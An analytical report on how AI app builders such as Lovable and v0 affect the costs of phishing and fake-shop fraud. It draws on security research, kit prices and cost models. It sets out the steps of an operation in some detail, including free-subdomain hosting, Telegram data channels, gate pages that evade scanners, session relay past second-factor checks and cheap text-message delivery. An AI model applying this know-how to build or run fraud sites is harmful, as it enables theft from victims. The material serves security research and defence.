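# AI app builders and the economics of phishing and online fraud sites

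## What a phishing operation needs and what an AI app builder supplies

In phishing, a fraudster poses as a bank, an employer, a delivery firm or another trusted party to get passwords, card numbers or money from a victim. It usually starts with an email or text message that links to a website resembling one the victim knows, and whatever the victim types there goes to the attacker. Related frauds also depend on websites, such as shops that take payment and ship nothing, or investment platforms that exist only to collect deposits.

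An AI app builder is a service that turns a written request into a working website or app and usually hosts the result. Two well-known examples are Lovable and v0, which is made by the hosting company Vercel. Lovable reported more than eight million users and over 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026, according to *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026). *Cybercriminals Abuse AI Website Creation App For Phishing*, which the email-security company Proofpoint published in August 2025, describes criminals building and hosting phishing pages on Lovable.

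It is hard to say whether AI app builders make phishing cheaper, because phishers had stopped building sites from scratch long before these tools appeared. Many use a phishing kit, a packaged set of files that reproduces a brand's page and sends what victims type to the attacker. Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild*, trace research on such kits back to 2008. It therefore helps to look at what each step of a phishing operation costs.

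### From the page to the payout

Suppose a fraudster wants the card details of people who are waiting for a parcel. (Proofpoint found a campaign of this sort on Lovable in June 2025, posing as UPS.)

The fraudster needs a page that looks like the delivery firm's, with a form on it. Venturi, Colajanni and colleagues (2022), in *Classification of Web Phishing Kits for early detection by platform providers*, call making the copy the most time-consuming and error-prone part of the operation. That is their judgement rather than a measurement, but it explains why phishing kits exist.

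The page needs a backend, the part of a website that runs on a server out of the visitor's sight. Without one, the form can't collect anything. Ji, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PhishGen*, count a phishing page as functional only if it captures what the victim types, processes it on the server and sends it to the attacker. In practice, the data goes by email or chat app. Ousat and colleagues analyzed 1,300 kits seen between 2020 and 2023 and found 456 email accounts set up to receive stolen data. They also found automated accounts on the messaging service Telegram in 43% of the kits from a live security feed, against 10% of those from a public collection. New automated Telegram accounts cost almost nothing to create. The researchers repeatedly checked the ones they found for 101 days and received 8,635 messages, which included 370 payment cards and 425 of the one-time codes that banks and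 other services send by SMS.

A phishing site also needs hosting, meaning a server that keeps it reachable, and a web address. Attackers like an address that resembles the real one, which requires registering a domain. Some domains are inexpensive, and Ousat and colleagues found that half of 22 kits aimed at Bank of America customers used cheap endings such as .info and .online. Attackers can instead use a free subdomain, an address under the host's own domain, such as name.lovable.app. It looks less like the bank's address, but blocking all of lovable.app would also block every honest site on it. Proofpoint still suggests that organisations consider allowing such services only by exception.

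Once the site is up, the fraudster has to get people to it. The delivery cost covers sending accounts, contact lists, the messages themselves and advertising. Fraudsters can use what they steal in one campaign to deliver the next. *A Case Study of a Phishing Cluster Targeting German Universities* (2026) reconstructs the route of 24 phishing emails involving 14 German academic institutions. The sender used valid university accounts, probably stolen in earlier phishing, to email the targets through another university's own mail server. Messages sent this way have the credibility of a real institution, which even a well-made website could not have supplied.

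The site also has to last long enough for people to click. Browsers and mail filters check links against blocklists of known malicious addresses, and hosts, domain registrars and platforms take down malicious sites when they learn of them. A phishing site's lifetime is the time between its going live and going offline. To extend it, many kits try to show the phishing page only to likely victims and hide it from the automated scanners that feed blocklists. Some attackers instead use a gate page, a harmless-looking first page that sends the victim on to the real phishing page. Gate pages often include a CAPTCHA, a small puzzle meant to stop automated visitors.

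Estimates of how common these defences are vary. Venturi and colleagues found at least one evasion technique in 920 of 2,245 kits (41%), while the newer study found at least one in all but 284 of 1,300 (78%). These figures don't establish a trend, because the earlier team looked for only three server-side techniques, the newer study looked for a wider range, and the kits came from different collections. Both counts support the view that many phishers have used unsophisticated tools.

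The last step is cashing out, or turning the data into money. A stolen card is worth something until the issuer cancels it. When Ousat and colleagues passed their 370 cards to the major issuers, the issuers cancelled all that were still active. Attackers can steal cryptocurrency immediately, since a victim who connects a wallet to a malicious page may lose what is in it. Passwords are harder to use because many accounts now ask for a second factor, such as a code or an approval on a phone. Session relay, also called adversary-in-the-middle, gets past many of these checks. The fake page passes the victim's login to the real site live, the victim completes the second factor, and the attacker steals the resulting logged-in session and then hardly needs the password.

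### What phishers could already buy

Ousat and colleagues divide a phishing kit into three parts: page templates, a channel for the stolen data, and a filter for incoming visitors. These supply the page and the backend and partly solve the blocklist problem. According to Venturi and colleagues, the buyer enters an email address to receive the stolen data, uploads the files to a server, unpacks them and starts sending messages. A small group of skilled developers writes kits for a much larger group of users. The developers tend to earn by selling many copies, so they reuse their own code heavily.

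The buyer of a phishing kit still has to find a server and a web address. Phishing-as-a-service removes that work too. Here the term means a phishing kit rented by subscription, with the seller running the hosting, updates and control panel, though Venturi and colleagues use it more loosely for the whole trade in kits. The better-equipped services, such as Tycoon, which Proofpoint encountered repeatedly in 2025, include session relay.

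### What happens to a written request

The user of an AI app builder describes a site in ordinary language, and the service generates the code, shows a preview, and makes changes on request. A site that stores what visitors submit or lets them log in needs a backend, which Lovable sets up by default. This backend includes a database, user accounts, file storage and server functions, with a monthly allowance even on the free plan. Vercel gives v0 users comparable help. DeHarty (2026), in *Steal Smarter, Not Harder*, written for the email-security company Cofense, points out that Vercel also connects to Telegram, so a site can report each new entry to its owner as it arrives.

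Publishing a site from Lovable's dialog takes two clicks and is free. Lovable hosts the site on its own servers, with an encrypted connection and an address ending in lovable.app. A quick scan at publication checks the app for security holes, such as badly set database permissions. Separate checks, which Lovable told Proofpoint it had introduced in July 2025, are meant to detect pages that imitate a bank.

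Unlike a chatbot that writes code, an AI app builder also supplies hosting and an initial web address. Ji and colleagues tested models on their own and deliberately left hosting, domain registration and takedown evasion out of their study, because a model produces only code.

The fraudster still has to get most of the rest elsewhere. An app built on Lovable can send email only from a domain its owner holds, which falls well short of bulk mailing to strangers. The builders generally don't provide session relay either. In the Tycoon campaigns that Proofpoint followed, Lovable hosted only the CAPTCHA gate page, and the rented service behind it carried out the theft.

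| Step | Phishing kit | Phishing-as-a-service | AI app builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page | Yes, for particular brands | Yes, for particular brands | Yes, on request |
| Backend | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hosting | No | Yes | Yes |
| Web address | No | Depends on the service | Free subdomain; own domain on paid plans |
| Filtering visitors | Often | Often | Only if the user builds it, for instance as a gate page |
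| Session relay | Not in simple kits | In services such as Tycoon | Not as a rule |
| Delivery | No | Mostly the customer's job | No |
| Cashing out | No | Mostly the customer's job | No |

DeHarty writes that Vercel's AI tool combines all the components of a phishing kit bought on the dark web. That seems fair for the page, backend and data channel, and the tool's hosting goes beyond what a plain kit offers. The comparison does not hold for a rented phishing service with session relay.

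### What the builders charge

Published accounts of the abuse go out of date quickly because prices and limits change often. Proofpoint reported in 2025 that Lovable gave free users five prompts a day. Lovable now gives each free workspace five build credits a day, up to 30 a month, so someone who uses the full allowance every day runs out after six days. The company's own examples use about 2 credits for a landing page with images and 1.2 for adding a login, so one day's allowance covers a page with a login and a few corrections. Because the allowance belongs to a workspace, whatever stops one person from opening many free workspaces matters at least as much as the cap.

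Lovable's cheapest paid plan, Pro, cost $25 a month in June 2026, according to its *Pricing* page. It adds 100 monthly credits, removes the "Edit with Lovable" badge that free sites carry, and allows a custom domain. According to Lovable's *Does my plan include a free custom domain?*, the domain itself costs extra. For a fraudster, the features worth paying for are the badge removal and the custom domain, since the badge and the default address can both reveal that a bank page is fake.

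In mid-2025, according to Proofpoint, only paying Lovable customers could make a project private, and anyone could copy and alter a free user's project, including a phishing page. Lovable made new projects private to their workspace on every plan from 6 November 2025 and abolished public projects on 22 April 2026. Outsiders can now copy a project only if its owner allows it. These changes removed a free supply of templates, but they also gave free users privacy they previously had to pay for.

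Vercel prices its hosting service and v0, its AI tool, separately. DeHarty reported in May 2026 that the pro tier cost at least $20 a month, which matches the hosting service's Pro plan at $20 a month per developer. v0 also had a $20 plan, but by June 2026 its *Pricing* page listed that plan as closed to new users, and in August v0's *Plans and Pricing* put the cheapest paid plan at $30 per user a month. The free version of v0 includes $5 of monthly credits and seven messages a day, and lets users publish the result on Vercel.

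Vercel's free hosting plan allows up to 200 projects and 100 deployments a day. Vercel's *Fair Use Guidelines* restrict the plan to personal, non-commercial sites, and asking visitors for payment counts as commercial. Someone committing card fraud will not care about that rule, so it hinders them only as far as Vercel enforces it. Other builders also limit their free plans. Replit, for example, allows one published app and lets only paying users remove its badge.

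A fraudster who accepts the badge and the free subdomain pays nothing. Removing the badge and using a custom domain costs $25 to $30 for a month, plus the price of the domain.

### Shops, investment sites and false subscriptions

Much online fraud does not imitate a login page, and phishing kits cover this kind of fraud unevenly. Of the 1,300 kits in Ousat and colleagues' collection, 40 targeted shops and 67 targeted streaming services, compared with 186 that targeted banks. These kits imitate real companies, as do fake subscription pages. DeHarty describes a copy of Spotify on Vercel that took the victim's login and then asked for a credit card.

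An invented shop or investment platform needs a consistent name, design, product pages and text, and with no original to copy, somebody until recently had to produce all of them. Proofpoint says of its own cases that cloning an existing site was always possible, but creating a new one that could pass for a legitimate business took time and effort. If AI app builders save fraudsters significant money, they are more likely to do so on invented sites than on copied bank pages.

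Cashing out is harder for a fake shop than for a plain phishing page, because a shop has to take payments. Lovable offers a built-in checkout through the payment company Paddle, which verifies the seller's identity, usually within a day, before the checkout accepts real cards. A plain phishing page doesn't have to pass this check. A fraudster can avoid it by asking for a bank transfer or cryptocurrency, but this may put some buyers off.

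### Cheaper than what?

Proofpoint and DeHarty both argue that AI builders lower the barrier to entry. Both compare them with the days when a convincing fake site took a skilled developer or a lot of time, and by that comparison the drop is large. But Ousat and colleagues say phishing kits had already cut the cost of large campaigns and opened them to people with little technical skill. Some kits are free, so a builder cannot supply the page for less.

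An AI app builder might save a fraudster the rest of the setup, which includes finding a server, getting a web address, adapting a template to a brand that no kit covers, and rebuilding after a takedown. Each of these steps was already easy for some attackers and an obstacle for others. The relevant comparison is therefore between a fraudster using an AI app builder and the same fraudster using a cheap or free kit on cheap hosting, with equal delivery costs.

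## A cost model of a phishing site

With delivery costs held equal, comparing an AI app builder with a phishing kit is mostly arithmetic. The profit from one phishing site is

Profit = v·L·r·p − c − S

where v is the number of visitors per hour and L is the site's lifetime in hours, so v·L people reach the page before it goes offline. A share r of them submit usable data, and each capture is worth p dollars to the attacker. On the cost side, c covers the page, the labour of setting it up, the hosting and the web address, and S is the delivery cost for that site.

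Profit is zero at the break-even lifetime, the time a site has to stay up before it pays for itself:

L\* = (c + S) / (v·r·p)

This model is crude, because clicks bunch together after each batch of messages and a blocklist warning can cut v long before the site goes offline. It still shows that an AI app builder lowers c and barely changes the rest of the formula, since the builder brings no visitors and a stolen password sells for the same price whichever tool made the page. Takedowns shorten L. Because c and S enter the formula only as a sum, a saving on c shortens the break-even lifetime a lot when delivery is cheap but hardly at all when it is expensive.

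### Fifty sites a month

Suppose a fraudster runs 50 sites a month. Each gets 10 visitors an hour, and 5% of them submit a login worth $5, so a site earns $2.50 an hour. These figures are all assumptions, but some evidence is available for comparison.

Silent Push's *Smishing Triad* describes server logs from a Chinese group that phishes by text message. Part of the group's infrastructure drew over a million page visits in 20 days, or about 50,000 a day. ThaiCERT's *Smishing Triad* (2025) links the same group to more than 194,000 domains in a campaign dating from January 2024, or roughly 290 new domains a day. Dividing daily visits by daily new domains gives around 170 visits per domain, or 17 hours at the assumed rate. The two counts cover different periods and different parts of the operation, so this estimate is accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

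The security company NCC Group ran more than 1,300 simulated phishing campaigns on its customers' employees, and about half of the people who clicked went on to enter credentials. Real phishing sites also get visits from scanners, and some of the passwords people type are wrong or useless without a second factor, so 5% is a cautious guess for the share of visitors who submit usable data.

A phishing service with session relay like Tycoon's, at $350 a month, costs $7 a site when spread over 50 sites. A $20 app builder plan costs $0.40 a site. If delivery costs $50 a site, switching to the builder lowers the total from $57 to $50.40 and the break-even lifetime from 22.8 hours to 20.2, or 12%. If delivery costs $5, the total falls from $12 to $5.40 and the break-even lifetime from 4.8 hours to 2.2, or 55%. The assumptions about visitors and logins affect the hours but not the percentages.

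The percentages depend on how many sites the fraudster runs. Someone who runs one site a month pays $350 for it with a rented service or $20 with an AI builder. If delivery costs another $50 per site, the builder cuts the break-even lifetime by 82%. At 500 sites a month, the reduction is about 1%. The saving therefore goes mainly to small operators, who are also the least likely to have rented a $350 service.

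Fifty sites on one cheap plan may also be optimistic because of usage limits. The 100 credits that Lovable's paid plan adds each month would cover about 31 landing pages with a login. To reach 50, the fraudster would have to use the free daily credits as well or copy a finished project. The plan's price matters less, since even a $30 plan comes to $0.60 a site across 50 sites.

### Free kits and missing kits

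Compared with a free kit, a builder can save a phisher only labour, so the saving depends on how long each job takes. The table assumes that the phisher values an hour of work at $10 and uses free hosting with either tool. It assumes one hour to set up a free kit, half an hour to make a page with a builder, and five hours to code a page by hand. The first row excludes labour.

| What the fraudster would otherwise use | Cost per site without builder | Cost per site with builder | Fall in break-even lifetime, S = $50 | Fall in break-even lifetime, S = $5 |
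|---|---|---|---|---|
| $350 service over 50 sites | $7 | $0.40 | 12% | 55% |
| Free kit | $10 | $5 | 8% | 33% |
| No kit available, page coded by hand | $50 | $5 | 45% | 82% |

Adding the same $5 of labour to each side of the first row would reduce its 55% to 39%, so the headline figure for cheap delivery is somewhat high.

A fraudster who has to generate a page several times may do more work than the free kit would have required, which would reverse the comparison in the free-kit row. Ji and colleagues found that 38.7% of the pages they generated with language models could collect and store a victim's data, compared with 57.8% of real kits, although three strong models did better than the kits.

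The biggest saving is in the last row. It applies to brands that no kit covers and to invented shops and investment sites.

### What session relay is worth

Unlike the $20 builder plan, the $350 service includes session relay, which raises r and p in the model. At 50 sites a month, the service costs $6.60 more per site. Relay covers that difference if it adds the same amount of revenue per site, which is less than two extra $5 logins. It could easily add that much on sites that target bank or corporate accounts, but it adds little on a page that only collects card numbers.

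Kits can also cost their buyers money beyond the purchase price. Herley and Florêncio's *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* cites earlier studies that found hidden code in phishing kits sending a copy of the stolen data to the kit's author. The buyer then competes with the author to empty the same accounts, which lowers p. A page from a commercial builder presumably has no such code, an advantage that c doesn't include.

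### Takedown and replacement

At $2.50 an hour, a takedown that comes only 2.6 hours earlier offsets the full $6.60 that the builder saves.

It does so only if the fraudster can't replace the site cheaply. A subscription costs the same whether the fraudster launches one site or 50, so a replacement costs only the extra labour plus any new address. This is true of both the rented phishing service and the builder, so the averages of $7 and $0.40 exaggerate the difference between them. A builder's free subdomain may still save the price of another domain.

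Whether replacing the site is profitable then depends on delivery. If the link in the original messages led straight to the dead site, the fraudster has to spend S again. If it led to a gate page that is still up, the fraudster can send later visitors to the new site and pay nothing more for delivery. Suppose the replacement costs $1 in labour. It breaks even after 24 minutes if delivery is already paid for, but only after more than 20 hours if the fraudster has to spend another $50 on delivery.

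### What delivery costs

The assumed $5 and $50 need checking against real prices, but the available price data is patchy and the email prices are old. *Malware Finances and Operations* (Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley, 2023) repeats figures from a 2011 study of $100 to $500 per million emails sent, plus $25 to $50 per million addresses. At the top of both ranges, $5 pays for about 9,000 emails and $50 for about 90,000. Mail filters have changed a great deal since 2011, so an email that reaches an inbox today could cost far more.

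Each text message costs more. Resecurity's *Smishing Triad is now targeting toll payment services* reports that an underground bulk service charges around $8 to send 1,000 phishing texts to British consumers. TechFinitive's *The hacking devil is in the text message details* gives a price of $0.02 a text, or $20 per 1,000, on the Devil-Traff platform, which has a minimum deposit of $10. At these prices, $50 buys between 2,500 and 6,250 texts.

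Some fraudsters bypass the phone networks. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Chinese groups send their lures over Apple's iMessage and over RCS, the newer messaging standard on Android phones, and that almost all of them arrive until Apple or Google suspends the sending accounts. The cost is then mostly the price of accounts. In DomainTools' *SecuritySnack*, one shop charges about $3.20 for a ready-made social media account. A messaging account at that price would have to send 400 messages before suspension to match the British bulk price per message.

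Delivery can also have a fixed cost. *SpamGPT cybercrime toolkit enables large-scale automated phishing campaigns in 2025* (Çelebi, 2025) describes a bulk-mailing toolkit on sale for $5,000. Spread over 50 sites a month for a year, that is $8.33 a site, which is more than the phishing service costs per site in the example.

At the other extreme, delivery through stolen mailboxes, as in the German university case, can cost almost nothing, and a cheap page matters most there.

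### What a stolen account is worth

Nurmi and colleagues also collected prices for stolen access from April 2019 to May 2022 by crawling Genesis Market, a criminal marketplace that the FBI seized in 2023. The median asking price was $5, and 91% of prices fell between $1 and $20. Each listing held everything that malware had taken from one victim's browser, covering 48 services on average, so the median price works out to about ten cents per service.

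The researchers took their figure for single accounts from Database Market, where the median price was $7 and 91% of prices fell between $1 and $30. Vendors' listings had no standard format, so the researchers checked a random sample of 599 of the 33,896 pages by hand.

*SoK*, Marjanov and Hutchings' review of 15 years of research on markets for stolen data, reports a mean asking price of $13.57 and a median of $6 for stolen logins in 2019. Listings for cards, databases and logins in 2022 averaged $15. Marjanov and Hutchings see a slight downward trend in prices over the years, probably because supply is so large, but warn that the studies are not directly comparable.

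The newest prices are in *Following the digital trail*, published on Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky. They are asking prices on dark web forums in 2025 and vary enormously by type of account. The table compares some of the averages with the four total costs in the worked example and shows how many captures a site would need to cover each cost.

| Account type | Average price, 2025 | Service, S = $50 ($57) | Builder, S = $50 ($50.40) | Service, S = $5 ($12) | Builder, S = $5 ($5.40) |
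|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global internet portal | $0.90 | 64 | 56 | 14 | 6 |
| Social media | $3 | 19 | 17 | 4 | 2 |
| Gaming | $6 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Online store | $20 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Crypto platform | $105 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bank | $350 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A single stolen bank or crypto login pays for the site whichever tool built it, so the price of the site should hardly affect whether fraudsters target those accounts. The price matters most for low-value accounts whose owners can be reached at little cost.

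These are all asking prices, and Herley and Florêncio give good reasons to distrust them as a measure of p. A buyer can't check a stolen login before paying for it, and the seller can sell it several times. Honest sellers therefore get less than their goods are worth and tend to leave, while cheats stay. Economists call this a market for lemons. The logins that reach an open market are mostly easy to steal and hard to turn into money. A fraudster may therefore earn much more than the market price, or nothing, depending on whether they can empty the account.

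Thieves can also cash out only a limited number of accounts. Herley explains in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* that banks reverse most fraudulent transfers once they discover them. Thieves therefore need money mules, people who receive the stolen money and pass it on in a form that banks can't reverse. Each mule can handle only one or two transfers, so a thief with 100 bank passwords and three mules gains nothing from a 101st password, or from a cheaper site that collects it.

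### Campaigns that no free page can rescue

The model so far treats S as a fixed sum, but visitors come from messages and messages cost money. If M is the number of messages, s the price of each, and k the share that bring a visitor, the profit becomes

Profit = M·(k·r·p − s) − c

and the page is a one-off cost that the margin on each message has to cover.

If 1% of texts bring a visitor and, as before, 5% of visitors submit a usable login, a fraudster gets one login per 2,000 texts. Those texts cost $16 at Resecurity's price and $40 at Devil-Traff's, so selling logins for $5 each loses money at any volume, even if the page is free. Bank logins sold at Kaspersky's average of $350 would be very profitable at either texting price, which may be part of the reason groups that phish by text go after bank accounts and cards.

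Email campaigns can fail in the same way. Herley and Florêncio cite a team that tracked a network of hijacked computers sending advertising spam. The 350 million emails led to 28 sales worth $2,731.88 in total, or under $8 per million emails, while the lowest price on the 2011 list was $100.

When stolen logins sell for more than the messages cost, a cheaper page lets smaller campaigns break even. If 2,000 texts cost $16 and yield one online-store login that sells for $20, they leave $4 to cover the page. At that rate, a $7 page takes 3,500 texts to cover, and a $0.40 page takes 200. Campaigns that small could target the customers of one local bank or the staff of a single employer.

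Herley's work on scale explains why such campaigns used to be rare. He calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to its cost. Ordinary phishing is scalable, but attacks that need research or conversation for each victim are not. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, he argues that attackers who put effort into each victim reach so few people that they need victims of well above average value. An app builder lowers the value they need a little by making a custom page cheap, but researching each victim and cashing out take as much work as before. Language models may also be cutting the cost of the research, but that saving doesn't come from app builders.

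### Phishing as a commons

The arithmetic covers one fraudster whose rivals stand still. If everyone gets the same cheap tool, the outcome can be quite different.

*A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) borrows its model from the economics of fishing grounds. X is the pool of money that phishers could steal. Left alone, it grows at a rate f(X), which slows as the pool nears its limit. When phishers take H, the pool shrinks by m·H, where m is at least 1 because people who lose money tend to guard the rest more carefully. The pool is stable when f(X) = m·H.

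The pool shrinks as phishers put in more total effort, E. With no effort they steal nothing. If they phished everyone every day, there would soon be nothing left to steal, and the total take would also be zero. The take peaks somewhere in between.

No phisher can keep others out of the pool. Each hour of effort costs a, which is mostly what the phisher could have earned doing something else. As long as the average take per hour, H(E)/E, is above a, new phishers enter and existing ones work more. This stops when H(E) = a·E, at which point the average phisher earns no more than in another job. This is a tragedy of the commons, because phishers could steal more in total with less effort, but nobody can limit the effort.

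If a new tool lowers the cost of an hour's effort from a to b, early adopters profit until others copy them, and effort rises until the average take falls to b. Herley and Florêncio conclude that easier phishing reduces the total amount of money stolen. Herley told the trade publication Dark Reading, in *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job*, that automation lowers both the barrier to entry and the return.

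The conclusion holds only if phishers are already past the peak. Herley and Florêncio argue that they must be, because before the peak newcomers would keep arriving unless something kept them out or phishing at the peak cost more than it brought in. They add that one survey firm estimated that 66% of the population had already received phishing emails. But their argument depends heavily on costs being low enough for phishing at the peak to at least break even.

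The simplest curve with the right shape for the total take is H = E·(1 − E), where E = 1 is the effort that empties the pool. At a cost of a, effort settles at 1 − a and the total take at a·(1 − a). A lower cost therefore increases phishing, but the money stolen can rise or fall. If the cost falls from 0.4 to 0.2, effort rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and the take falls by a third, from 0.24 to 0.16, as Herley and Florêncio predict. If the cost falls from 0.9 to 0.7, effort rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and the take more than doubles, from 0.09 to 0.21.

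Phishing with copied login pages for large English-speaking banks looks like a heavily worked pool, where cheaper pages may well bring more attempts that each earn less. Fake shops, and phishing in the name of small organisations that no kit covers, could still be short of the peak, because those sites used to take a lot of work to make. This is a guess, but it fits the table above, where the builder saved the most when no kit existed.

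### Who earns and who pays

Herley and Florêncio estimated US phishing losses at $61 million a year, about a fiftieth of the research firm Gartner's figure. They assumed that 0.37% of 165 million web users typed a password into a phishing site each year, that half of them had an account compromised, and that each of those lost $200. They said the estimate could be off by a factor of two or more. Divided among the 113,000 participants that another team had counted in an underground market, the losses come to roughly $540 each. This is only a rough figure, because not all of those participants were phishers.

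However, CyberMaterial's *Smishing Triad tied to global phishing* repeats reports that the Smishing Triad made more than $1 billion in three years, a figure that ThaiCERT traces to the Wall Street Journal. Even allowing for inflation and the group's worldwide reach, over $300 million a year is hard to reconcile with a business in which nobody gets rich.

The theory can account for some of this because it describes the average phisher. Herley and Florêncio's work on underground markets distinguishes organised groups, whose members trust each other and avoid the cheats, from a lower tier of newcomers who trade with strangers and earn little. The Smishing Triad is a loose federation of phishing-as-a-service operators, according to a security firm cited by Krebs on Security, so many people presumably share the billion. Herley also thinks the sellers of infrastructure probably capture much of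 the value in cybercrime. A skilled group has lower costs than a newcomer who only just breaks even, and it keeps the difference as profit.

AI app builders therefore affect earnings unevenly. The page is a trivial expense for organised groups, whose advantage lies in delivery and cashing out. Newcomers save more, but competition eliminates their profits. Herley and Florêncio add that stories of easy money keep drawing in newcomers who lose money by phishing and are soon replaced.

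Phishers' earnings are a poor guide to the damage they do. Victims spend time recovering accounts, banks and employers pay for the clean-up, and people stop trusting genuine messages. The profit formula leaves out these harms because they aren't income for the attacker. Herley and Florêncio note that if stolen money were the only concern, governments could fight phishing by encouraging as many people as possible to try it, since the competition would reduce the takings. They reject the idea because they consider the erosion of trust in email and online shopping worse than the loss of the stolen money. By the same reasoning, a tool that doubled the number of phishing sites would do harm even if it left phishers no richer.

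## What phishing kits cost and who sells them

How much money an AI app builder saves a fraudster depends on what they would otherwise have paid, which for a copied login page depends mostly on the price of a phishing kit. Researchers find out which kits phishers use by recovering them from the servers of live phishing sites. Security companies collect asking prices from the forums and Telegram channels where sellers advertise, but hardly anyone outside the trade sees an actual sale.

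### Kits recovered from live sites

Some phishers forget to delete a kit's archive after unpacking it, and if the server lets visitors browse its folders, anyone can download the archive. Most studies of kits depend on archives left behind this way.

Ousat and colleagues took 732 kits from a security company's feed of newly found phishing sites between 21 December 2022 and 20 March 2023. They added 589 kits from a public collection and removed 21 duplicates, leaving 1,300. Besides the 456 email accounts, the code contained access tokens for 353 automated Telegram accounts. The researchers queried the 292 accounts found in kits from the company's feed every three hours. Over 101 days they received 8,635 messages, about 30 per account, or one every three or four days. A single victim can generate several messages. All 370 payment cards came from 33 kits. Most kits in use seem to earn their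 users little, although some of the accounts may already have been abandoned.

For *Beneath the Phishing Scripts*, Lee, Hur and Kim (2024) ran a crawler every 15 minutes for 18 months and collected 4,153 kits and 2.4 million phishing pages. They sorted the kits by how they handle a victim. Some collect everything in one step, some use several steps, and some let the attacker follow along in real time and use a one-time code before it expires.

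*What's in Phishers* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest recent collection of phishing kits. Between July 2021 and January 2024, the study's crawler recovered 18,865 archives from 1.2 million phishing websites, and 13,344 of those archives were distinct kits. Fewer than 2% of the sites yielded a kit. Imperva acknowledges in *Our Analysis of 1,019 Phishing Kits* that such samples lean towards inexperienced attackers, the ones who leave their files behind. Rented services are also largely missing, because the seller runs the hosting and the customer may never handle the files.

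The studies also overlap. Doowon Kim co-authored Lee's paper, Lim's paper and *PhishGen*, and the last two drew their kits from the same industry feed, run by the Anti-Phishing Working Group. Agreement between these studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent samples would be.

### The same code again and again

*Phishing Kits Source Code Similarity Distribution* compares 20,871 kits, with 182 million lines of code, that forensic teams had recovered from attacks. About 90% of the kits shared at least 90% of their code with some other kit. In 40% of cases, the difference was fewer than about 1,000 programming words (names, constants, pieces of text and so on). The researchers built a family tree by linking each kit to its closest relative, and it was very different from the tree for WordPress, the ordinary website software they used as a check. They think kits spread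 as identical or nearly identical copies that take little work to change.

The 90% figure probably understates how many people write kits, because two kits that imitate the same bank will both contain the bank's own page code, whoever assembled them. Ousat and colleagues used a stricter measure, comparing only the structure of the server code, and found that 276 of their 1,300 kits (21%) were identical to another. Their largest cluster held 17 kits aimed at banks, including Wells Fargo and Bank of America, which appeared between November 2022 and late February 2023. These kits differed in the messages they showed victims, a few intermediate pages and where they sent the data.

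Plain duplication is also common. Lim and colleagues discarded 5,521 archives, 29% of their downloads, because each had the same contents or the same folders and file names as another. One kit had 97 duplicates. *Characterizing Phishing Pages by JavaScript Capabilities* (2025) uses a test set of 548 kit families across 4,562 web addresses, about eight per family. The set is not a census, so the true average could be quite different.

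Sellers and customers can both copy a kit for free, so it is hard to charge much for one that does nothing special. Ousat and colleagues argue that reuse also makes kits easier to detect in bulk, because their code is predictable. A page that an AI app builder writes from scratch might escape that particular check. The cost model does not include this possible advantage.

### What sellers ask

Basic phishing kits are free or cheap. The security company Radware collected posts from the forums BreachForums, Cracked and Lolz throughout January 2026 and found a phishing kit for Microsoft Office 365 on sale there for less than $100.

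Renting can be cheaper still. Infoblox's *Dark Side of the PhaaS* (2026) describes the kits that thieves use to trick owners of stolen iPhones into unlocking them. Infoblox linked this trade to more than 10,000 domains. A thief can buy a complete kit and run it, or rent access to another operator's control panel from $35 a month. Infoblox calls the kit "the cheap part" and says the money is in the paid services behind it.

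Phishing kits that include session relay cost more. Tycoon 2FA rented for $120 for ten days or $350 a month before its shutdown. Comparable services cost about as much in earlier years. Resecurity put EvilProxy at $400 a month in 2022, and the security company Group-IB reported in 2023 that W3LL charged $500 for the first three months and $150 a month after that. SC Media's *EvilTokens phishing service scales attacks 1,380% with AI integration* (2026) lists EvilTokens tiers from $600 to $1,500 but doesn't give the billing period.

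Kits sold with their source code cost the most. According to ZeroFox's *The Underground Economist*, a forum user calling himself Bach asked $10,000 in July 2026 for a kit that empties accounts on Polymarket, a cryptocurrency prediction market. ZeroFox labels Bach an untested actor, so he may not have found a buyer at that price.

| Offer | Asking price | Date | Session relay or similar |
|---|---|---|---|
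| Kits from public collections | Free | Any | No |
| Panel for unlocking stolen iPhones | From $35 a month | November 2026 | Not stated |
| Office 365 kit on a forum | Under $100 | January 2026 | Not stated |
| Tycoon | $120 for ten days, $350 a month | Before its shutdown | Yes |
| EvilProxy | $400 a month | 2022 | Yes |
| W3LL | $500 for three months, then $150 a month | 2023 | Yes |
| EvilTokens | $600 to $1,500 | June 2026 | Gets past second-factor checks another way |
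| Source code of a Polymarket kit | $10,000 | July 2026 | Not stated |

The 82% saving given earlier for someone who runs a single site assumed a $350 rental. Most such people would have taken Tycoon's ten-day rental instead, which reduces the saving to 59%. Compared with a $35 panel, the saving is 18%, if a panel that cheap exists for the brand in question.

### The $249 toolkit behind false subscriptions

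Fraudsters can build sites for invented companies, which no phishing kit can copy, from a commercial website starter kit instead of an AI app builder. *Scammers use genuine Google sign-ins to sell costly, unverified AI subscriptions* (Markovic, 2026) summarises one such case, a network that the security company Malwarebytes described in September 2026. More than 100 websites sold AI subscriptions for anything from under $10 a month to over $2,000 a year. Some borrowed the names of real products, such as GPT-6 Astra and DaVinci Resolve, and others used brands with no public history. All of them came from the same starter kit, which costs $249 once, with extra templates at about $2 each.

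The starter kit is ordinary software for launching an online service, not a phishing kit, and it includes user accounts, billing tools, file storage and administrator controls. Visitors to the sites signed in through Google's real login screen, not a fake password form, and then saw the paid plans. Some pages still carried the starter kit's demo banners and generic testimonials.

Malwarebytes suspects that a single operator or a closely connected group is behind the sites. If so, the toolkit with 100 extra templates cost about $449, or $4.50 a site. Branding each copy might take half an hour, the time the cost model allows for making a page with a builder. If it does, and hosting is free either way, using a builder instead of the kit would shorten the break-even lifetime by 8% when delivery costs $50 a site and by 31% when it costs $5. The earlier table gave 45% and 82% because it compared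 the builder with five hours of coding by hand.

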